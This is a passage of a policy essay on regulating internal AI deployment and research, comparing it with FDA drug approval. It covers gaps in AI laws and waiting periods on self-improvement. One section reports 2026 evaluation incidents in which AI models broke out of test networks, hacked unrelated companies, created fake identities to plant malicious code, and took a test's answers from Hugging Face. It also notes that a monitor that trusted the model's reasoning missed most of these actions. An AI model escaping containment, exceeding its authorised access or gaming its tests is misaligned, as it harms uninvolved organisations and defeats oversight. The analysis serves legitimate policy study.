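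The two estimates are closer than they look. The first is equivalent to about three and a half months of life per patient and the second to about five. Both suggest that early access to cancer drugs has saved far more years of life than it has lost. Neither average is a good guide to what a particular patient will gain, which will probably be either nothing or much more than the average.

The strongest objection in the second study is that early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American analysts often treat $150,000 as the most worth paying for a year of life. If Medicare could have gained years at that price elsewhere, the same money would have bought about 134,000 years.

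Whether early sale is worthwhile depends on the disease and on how quickly the regulator removes ineffective drugs. Suppose an effective drug adds g years to a patient's life and an ineffective one takes away d years through side effects. Suppose also that ineffective drugs stay on sale k times as long as effective drugs take to win regular approval. Early sale then adds more years of life than it takes away if the drug's chance of working is above kd/(g + kd).

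Naci and colleagues provide a rough value for k. Among breast cancer drugs, those that lengthened lives took an average of 16 months to get regular approval, while the others took 36 months to reach regular approval or withdrawal, about 2.2 times as long. In the table, each patient given an ineffective drug is assumed to lose a tenth of a year.

| Gain from an effective drug | Chance of working needed if failures leave as fast as successes win approval | Chance needed if failures stay 2.2 times as long |
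|---|---|---|
| Half a year of life | 17% | 31% |
| A twentieth of a year | 67% | 81% |

A drug with a one-in-three chance of working may therefore be worth selling early for a deadly cancer, but it isn't for a condition in which the possible gain is small. The calculation counts only length of life and leaves out what patients lose when early sales make it harder to find out whether a drug works.

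Patients would lose little from faster withdrawal, because the best drugs tend to be confirmed to work quickly. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials. Drugs that lengthened lives took a median of 2.2 years to move from accelerated to full approval, compared with 3.7 years for those that did not.

Patients can also get some drugs before regulators decide whether to allow their sale. Under expanded access, a seriously ill person who cannot join a trial may receive an experimental drug if the company and the FDA agree. The FDA allows more than 99% of requests. More than 4,000 people received AZT through a similar programme before its approval. The company has to account for every patient, and it can stop supplying the drug if the trials fail. But expanded access helps fewer people than general sale, because companies earn little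 or nothing from it and can refuse.

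## Is a company's own use of its AI model research or deployment?

While the FDA reviews a drug, the company earns little or nothing from it, and few people outside trials can take it. An AI model, by contrast, may already be writing its developer's software and running experiments for its successor before its release, whether or not any regulator has reviewed it. A regulator that wants to license research and deployment separately has to decide which permission covers this internal use.

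### Three uses of an unreleased model

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is still being built during development, whereas in internal deployment it does real work that benefits the company. External deployment, or release, gives customers or the public access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly divides safeguards by stage: research has sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment has alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment has protection against misuse at scale.

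Suppose evaluators give a new model hacking problems on an isolated network and discard its output. This is clearly testing, although isolation can fail and models have broken into real systems during tests. It is less clear if the evaluators use the company's own code to make the test realistic and engineers keep the model's fixes.

A model that all staff use for their daily work is deployed in any ordinary sense, although the company might call this a trial because staff report faults and engineers correct them. Drug trials also treat patients while collecting data, but their plans specify in advance how many people will take part and when the trial will end. A company that gives a model to its whole staff doesn't have to set either limit.

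The hardest case is a model that runs experiments for the next model. The company can truthfully call this research, but a research permission normally covers studying a product, not using it to develop another. It is as if a drug company gave its chemists an unapproved stimulant so that they could develop the next drug sooner. Under Kwon and Casper's definition, this use is internal deployment. It also makes the deployment permission a weaker control, because a regulator's refusal to let the company sell the model will not remove what the model has already contributed to its successor.

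Staff may also work with a less restricted model than customers get. Kwon and Casper report that companies do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Fewer people use it than would use a released model, but it works much closer to the systems that are supposed to control it.

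### How much AI research AI already does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

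Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. In one regular test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Choosing what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of them, but choosing moments when the researcher had made a mistake favored the model.

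OpenAI's figures are more uneven. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

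The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

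*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

Someone who saw only released models could easily miss this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The steeper trend appears when METR adds models that Anthropic was using internally.

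The timing is also awkward for a regulator. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

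### Three gaps in four laws

Kwon and Casper examined how four regimes, as they stood in January 2026, would apply to internal deployment. Three had become law: the EU AI Act (with its code of practice for general-purpose models), California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The fourth, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), was a bill. They found the same three gaps in each.

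| Law | Unclear scope | One-off or periodic checks | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company's own use probably counts, but the boundaries are untested | The company judges whether a change is big enough for a new assessment | Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | No definition of "extensive" internal use | Quarterly summaries; the company decides which changes to disclose | Summaries omit the underlying data; no register of developers |
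| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53, and limited to models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53 | Summaries omit the underlying data; a register lists developers but not their internal models |
| AIREA (bill) | The ban on deployment applies only outside the company | Deployment is a single event; officials update Congress once a year | Officials can demand code and weights, but must know whom to ask |

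SB 53 and the RAISE Act address internal use most directly. A large developer must explain how it assesses the risk of catastrophe from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. It must publish reports before deployment only when it gives outsiders access.

Both laws require the developer to review its assessments before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither defines "extensively". A model that the whole staff uses would presumably qualify. But if twenty researchers use a model to run thousands of experiments, the answer depends on whether "extensively" refers to the number of users, the amount of work or how much the company relies on the results.

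AIREA's ban on unapproved deployment would not stop a company from using its own model, however powerful, because AIREA defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". It would still require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, even if they had released nothing.

The second gap arises because an internal model can change every day. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, so a company has a reason to release distinct versions, which can be tested. Its own staff may accept a model that engineers keep retraining, connecting to new tools and splitting into specialised copies. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March the model may be much more capable, even though the company considered each change too small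 to report.

The European code handles this better than the American laws because it ties new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power. However, a developer must update its safety case only when it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have materially undermined that case, and the developer makes that judgement.

The third gap is that a regulator often cannot demand to know what a company is running until it has established that the law applies, which it cannot do without that information. Internal models also escape the scrutiny of users, journalists and competitors, who notice problems in released models. Both state laws require companies to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. Through these rules, regulators may learn of an accident but not of the months of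 ordinary use that led to it. By contrast, a drug company sends the FDA its plans before it tests a drug on people, and federal inspectors work on site at nuclear plants.

Some companies have voluntarily begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic is working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. Such access helps, but the company can still control what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

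None of the four regimes requires a company to get permission before using its own model internally. SB 53 and the RAISE Act come closest, because they require the company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively, but the company itself decides whether to proceed.

### "Put into service" for "own use"

The EU AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company that deploys a system to its own staff in the EU probably has to comply. A company that limited internal use to an office in California could argue that this definition does not cover that use.

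Article 2(8), one of two exemptions for research, covers research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. It would cover a model under evaluation until staff began using the model for real work, because that use counts as putting the system into service.

Article 2(6) goes further and exempts some systems even after people have started using them, but only if they were "specifically developed" for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model running experiments for its successor should not qualify, though a company might claim that it does. They read the exemption as meant for systems such as models that researchers deliberately build with flaws in order to study them. Speeding up the development of a commercial model is research aimed at a product. The words "specifically" and "sole" also count against a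 general-purpose model that the company later sells. A model trained only to do AI research and never intended for sale would be a harder case.

The act also treats a general-purpose model separately from the system built around it. Its provision on scope mentions such models only when a company places them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Almost any useful internal model would meet this condition, since staff need an interface and tools to work with it.

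If regulators adopt that reading, a company could arguably owe them the detailed model report that the code requires when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework for internal models. What a company must report therefore depends largely on how the European Commission and the courts treat one sentence in a preamble, which helps to interpret the law but is not binding by itself.

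### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a new kind of restriction on internal use. Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. A mild form of this has gone on for years, for instance when a model writes code to filter training data. At the extreme, models would build their successors without people intervening or understanding the process. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

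Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. His proposals would also require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or deploying it internally. Companies would have to accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block internal deployment as well as release. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

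Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It says no incident prompted the decision. It has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

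The proposed law would stop companies from using a new model to "enhance the capabilities" of later ones, which plainly includes writing training data for them. Anthropic's pledge covers "research", so it is less clear whether writing training data would break it.

### How much time a wait buys

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous one. If each new model makes research m times as fast as the model before it, the work done during a wait of w days would have taken w/m days with the new model. The company therefore loses w(1 − 1/m) days per generation. The table shows the total delay over six generations.

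| Length of wait | New model makes research 1.25 times as fast | Twice as fast | No research at all during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 72 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 108 days | 270 days | 540 days |

A waiting period has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, and a greater effect when progress comes in large jumps. This is useful because large jumps are what make self-improvement dangerous. But a company could weaken the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which makes a model "significantly" more capable.

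In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of AI before it escapes control, which gives the 84 days in the top right of the table. He thinks six generations may be an overestimate and calls the offer far too small.

More detailed models give results of a similar size. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both used models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their results do not independently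 confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

Lifland expects the postponed training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is a little low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and Amodei are measuring different effects. Six weeks may be enough for Anthropic to lose its position among those companies but barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive, because its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime.

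### If nobody has to approve the end of the wait

A waiting period helps a regulator mainly if someone uses it to examine the model and can act on the results. The 30-day wait before an American drug trial protects volunteers because the FDA has the animal data and can put the trial on hold. Anthropic's 14-day pledge has no equivalent safeguard. If an evaluator found something alarming on the thirteenth day, the pledge would still let the company use the model on the fifteenth, although the company might well choose to wait.

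Amodei's full package would come closer to the FDA's arrangement. The risk assessment and outside tests would give the government evidence, and it would have the power to block internal deployment. This would be a form of default approval, since the company could proceed unless officials stopped it in time. How well this worked would depend on what officials had to prove. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of severe harm, and few internal models would meet that standard after 60 days.

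The wait could also end when the company meets a condition instead of on a fixed date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a similar condition at an earlier point, where developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI admits that making such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

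The best argument for a fixed wait is that officials can check a date without agreeing on whether a model is safe. Lifland supports giving the government power to block internal deployment but expects contested judgement calls, given the present state of risk assessment. A fixed wait avoids those disputes, but it may end before anyone has learned enough to judge the model's safety.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact weights. Staff could then use that model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The hash fixes the start of the wait and makes it harder to substitute a different model later. To catch gradual improvement, the rule would compare each version with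 the last model to complete its wait, not with the version before it. The wait might have to grow as models improve, because some faults appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.

### Safety research

Companies object that they need their best models for safety work. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. In an early demonstration by Anthropic, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

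Amodei's wait would allow this work, because it restricts only research on capabilities. The hash-based version would not, because it permits only safety testing. However, an auditor could release a particular model early to respond to an emergency.

The objection that a wait would slow safety research also conflicts with the complaint that a wait achieves little. If capability research barely slows because the previous model is nearly as good, safety research should barely slow either. If the new model is much better, the wait slows safety research more, but it also does more to slow the capability research it is meant to restrain.

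### Policing the line

Allowing safety research makes the rule harder to enforce. A method for supervising a stronger model may also make that model more useful, and fixing a crashing computer cluster helps every project that runs on it. Amodei's rule depends on the purpose of the work, so an inspector would have to read the model's logs and understand what the researchers were trying to do. The hash-based rule is simpler because almost any use during the wait would break it.

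Another weak point is when the wait starts. Anthropic's 14 days begin after it trains a model, but a developer can take usable versions of a model before training ends. An outside regulator would probably not notice if staff used one of these. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access might, so Amodei's wait depends heavily on the rest of his package.

### Rivals that do not wait

Anthropic's pledge does not bind its competitors. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei published his essay. If Anthropic waits and others do not, its new models may fall behind while the same dangerous capabilities appear elsewhere. Häggström considers this a poor excuse and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

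A federal law would address competition among American companies by making them all wait, but it would not bind companies in China. Lifland thinks this limits how long American companies can usefully wait. He believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause and seek an international agreement. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he does not want to stop development because he fears an authoritarian state would then build powerful AI first.

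## Can an AI model be tested without affecting the outside world?

Developers test AI models for hacking ability partly to decide what safeguards a release would need. Staged licensing assumes that such research does little harm, but during several of these tests in 2026, models broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the research.

### The incidents

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved tests by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models' cybersecurity skills. At Anthropic and Meta, the test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which evaluators hide a piece of information in a made-up computer network and ask the model to break in and find it. Evaluators often switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using a model for hacking, to find out what the model could do without them.

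In Anthropic's tests, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
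- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

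Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to the company demanding an explanation.

The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three organisations' systems in May. Irregular said the cause was the same as at the other developers. Google said Gemini treated the three sites as part of the test and stopped each time it identified a real company. Gemini reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

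In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got out of a network that was supposed to be sealed. The network's only outside connection was a service for installing software, and the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test they were taking.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, so the model took unauthorised actions in about one run in five.

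### Faulty containment

The models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet through open connections. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test network, and that neither it nor Irregular had checked every route out. A careful inspection would probably have prevented these incidents.

It might not have prevented OpenAI's, because nobody knew about the flaw. A test of hacking ability is unusual because the better the model performs, the less anyone can rely on its containment. The developer learns how good the model is only by running the test.

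### The models' own conduct

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real and their willingness to do harm to finish a task.

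Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it was given. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own, continued in most reruns.

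A choice Anthropic made during training may be part of the cause. It produced two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on exercises that reward a model for giving up when it cannot complete a task legitimately. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and it did only slightly worse on safety tests. It now considers this choice a mistake.

Anthropic's revised explanation is a reason for caution about Google's, which depends partly on what Gemini supposedly thought. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

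### Missing outside oversight

No regulator had to approve these tests beforehand, and some of the incidents went unnoticed for months.

| Tests | When the incidents happened | When the tester or developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September |
| Google | May | Late July, by Irregular's account | 18 September |
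| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. It searched about 141,000 test runs and found three, but missed a fourth. The two affected organisations it could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions either. Google confirmed its incidents after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

Government involvement alone would not have been enough. AISI is a public body with expert staff, but it learned of its incident from general network monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

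### Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before an AI system or model is placed on the market or put into service, whatever the developer's purpose. Other EU law still applies, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the act. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool on patients would fit this definition. A hacking test that accidentally reaches the internet fits badly, because the developer meant to run a simulation. AISI's test comes closer because it used the real internet deliberately, although it measured danger rather than compliance. If courts read the definition literally, a company that connects a model to the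 internet on purpose could face stricter rules than one that does so by mistake. The Convention on Biological Diversity avoids this problem with gene drives by treating an experimental release as a release.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers who doubt that the act applies argue that the incidents happened during testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also supports their case, because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market (*Preamble Recitals*, Springlex's online copy of the legislation). One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

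The best argument on the other side is Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from the "development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if the act covered nothing that happened before a sale. One reading that reconciles the two articles is that a company takes on the duty when it puts a model on the market, and must then answer for the risks it ran while building it. This reading would cover Opus 4.7, which Anthropic later released, but not OpenAI's prototype.

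If the exemption covers the tests, the main remaining protection is ordinary law. Laws against hacking generally punish people who break into systems intentionally, and nobody at these companies appears to have intended the attacks.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The developers' obligations had applied for a year by then, as Tech Policy Press notes, but all the known incidents happened before these powers took effect.

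OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

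The Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a claim close to the argument from Article 55. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had affected any organisations in the EU. Officially, it says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A company that broke the rules could have to pay up to 3% of its yearly sales.

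A formal investigation would not settle what Article 2(8) means, but a fine probably would, because the company could challenge it in court.

### Theft of model weights

A developer can end a test that has gone wrong by shutting the model down, but it cannot shut down a stolen copy, which the thief can retrain to remove its safeguards.

The risk of theft grows with the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

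Limits on outgoing traffic make a model's weights harder to steal because the weights are large. Suppose they take up a terabyte. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to copy them, but a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would make this take nearly four months, which gives the company time to notice. The limit does not stop an insider who can leave with the weights on a storage device.

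A badly contained test could also make it easier to steal a model's weights. OpenAI's models moved through its research network before they reached the internet, and a model that can do this might open a path to stored weights. Anthropic ran its tests on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive systems. Outside evaluators do not need the weights, because they can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

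### Remedies

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep those models off the internet by default. Evaluators should check the network before every evaluation and tell the model what is off limits. They should also make sure the model can complete the task, because models in several of the incidents looked elsewhere when they could not reach their target. Before the real test, evaluators should ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision.

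A regulator could make these practices conditions of a research permission. Since an unknown flaw can defeat any form of containment, the permission should also require someone to watch the test and be able to stop it. Monitoring must not rely on the model's explanations. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated as true the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

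One contractor's mistakes affected at least three developers, so licensing evaluators to a common standard could prevent several incidents at once. Blunt Rochester wants federal standards for testing and containment. But AISI's experience shows that even official, expert testers can misjudge a risk, and a costly licence could leave developers with fewer evaluators to choose from. Licensing would work best if the regulator inspected each high-risk test setup as well as the organisation running it.

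**Incident reports from the research stage.** OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's first three incidents, and Irregular says it alerted all the affected developers within days. This is good evidence that reporting works. But California's reporting law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or involve a catastrophe, and even a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's incidents probably would not have qualified. A better trigger would be any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not it did harm. The rule would also have to require companies to monitor for such access, because otherwise some incidents would go unnoticed and unreported.

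Isolated test sites do little to stop an outsider from stealing a model's weights, and a duty to report theft applies only after it has happened. A regulator could instead inspect a data centre before allowing training to begin, as Salvador proposes. Such conditions work better for security than for a model's conduct. When Anthropic chose between its two versions of Mythos 5, its tests found little difference between them, and a regulator with the same results might have approved the one Anthropic chose.

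### Realistic tests and safe tests

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. A regulator that relies on a test without internet access could approve a model it should have refused.

The earlier example offers a rough illustration. If a test is equally likely to pass a bad technology and to fail a good one, each percentage point of error lowers the value of the research by 1.5. Suppose that closing off the internet removes a one-in-ten chance of an accident but raises the error rate from 5% to 15%. The closed test is better only if an accident would do more than 150 worth of harm. A more dangerous model would do more harm in an accident, which favours the closed test, but it would also do more harm if approved by mistake. If the harm from mistaken approval is 2,000 instead of 200, each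 point of error lowers the research's value by 10.5, which makes realism seven times as valuable.

The realism a test needs depends on what it measures. To test whether a model can break into a particular kind of network, evaluators can build an accurate copy of it and seal it off. They can store the software the model needs inside the copy, or open connections to a short list of approved sites. AISI is now building finer controls of this kind, and staff will have to justify internet access each time.

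It is much harder to find out in a sealed environment how a model will treat real people and companies. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model correctly described at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning, so the results do not show how often these models would do the same to a target they recognised as real. Anthropic also designed the simulation to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

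An accident on the real internet revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, which Anthropic's planned safety tests had not. That does not justify repeating the accident, because the organisations that the models attacked never agreed to take part. Evaluators could ask companies to volunteer real systems for supervised attacks, as companies already do with human security testers. This would provide real targets without exposing organisations that had not consented, but a model might still behave differently if it could tell that someone had arranged the test.

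## What happens when the assessment is late or missing?

A well-designed test can't protect the public if the developer can release the product before the regulator has assessed the results. Under default approval, an application succeeds unless the regulator refuses it in time, which is how the International Seabed Authority (ISA) would judge a recommended mining plan. Under default refusal, the product stays off the market until the regulator approves it, as with new drugs in the United States.

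### The cost of running out of time

In the earlier example, a technology was equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a harm of 200, and research costing 10 revealed which. Let u be the probability that the regulator misses its deadline for assessing the results. Approving the technology by default then loses 50 on average, so the research is worth 40 − 100u. Refusing it by default gives up the good technologies along with the bad ones, so the research is worth 40 − 50u.

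A third rule gives the regulator an extension. If the extra time is enough to finish the review but reduces a good technology's value by a fifth, the research is worth 40 − 10u.

| Reviews unfinished at the deadline | Default approval | Default refusal | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 30 | 35 | 39 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 | 36 |
| 80% | −40 | 0 | 32 |

If a bad technology would do 2,000 worth of harm, default approval makes the research worthless once 4% of reviews are unfinished. The other two columns do not change.

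Default approval is better than default refusal for products that a regulator would approve without any research. Such a product must be at least two-thirds likely to be good if the harm is 200, and at least 95% likely if the harm is 2,000. The FDA uses both rules. It applies default approval to the start of a drug trial, which exposes few people and which it can still stop, and default refusal to sales.

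Under default approval, a company gains if the regulator is confused or overworked, so it has little reason to submit clear data early. Default refusal gives the company a reason to help the regulator finish, but it also lets the regulator put off a difficult decision while the company waits.

### Sixty days to object

Under the 1938 drug act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. The agency could extend this to 180 days if it needed longer to study the application.

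Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide under a rule that approved a drug by default if the reviewer did not act within 60 days. As the first 60 days ran out in November 1960, she told Richardson-Merrell that its application was incomplete. The company had to submit more data, which started a new 60-day period, and she did the same again when the new data did not satisfy her. Default approval did little harm here because the reviewer could restart the 60-day period. But Kelsey had to keep finding fault while the company complained to her superiors, and a busier or more timid reviewer could have let thalidomide onto the market by doing nothing.

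The 1962 law changed the default to refusal, although the agency was still supposed to approve the application or offer the company a hearing within 180 days. Reviews became much slower. By 1991 they took an average of 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

### The rush before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to speed targets. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News notes that no law required the FDA to meet these targets. But Congress had to renew the fees every five years, so the FDA risked losing much of its budget if it missed the targets.

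In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter (who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. New drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning.

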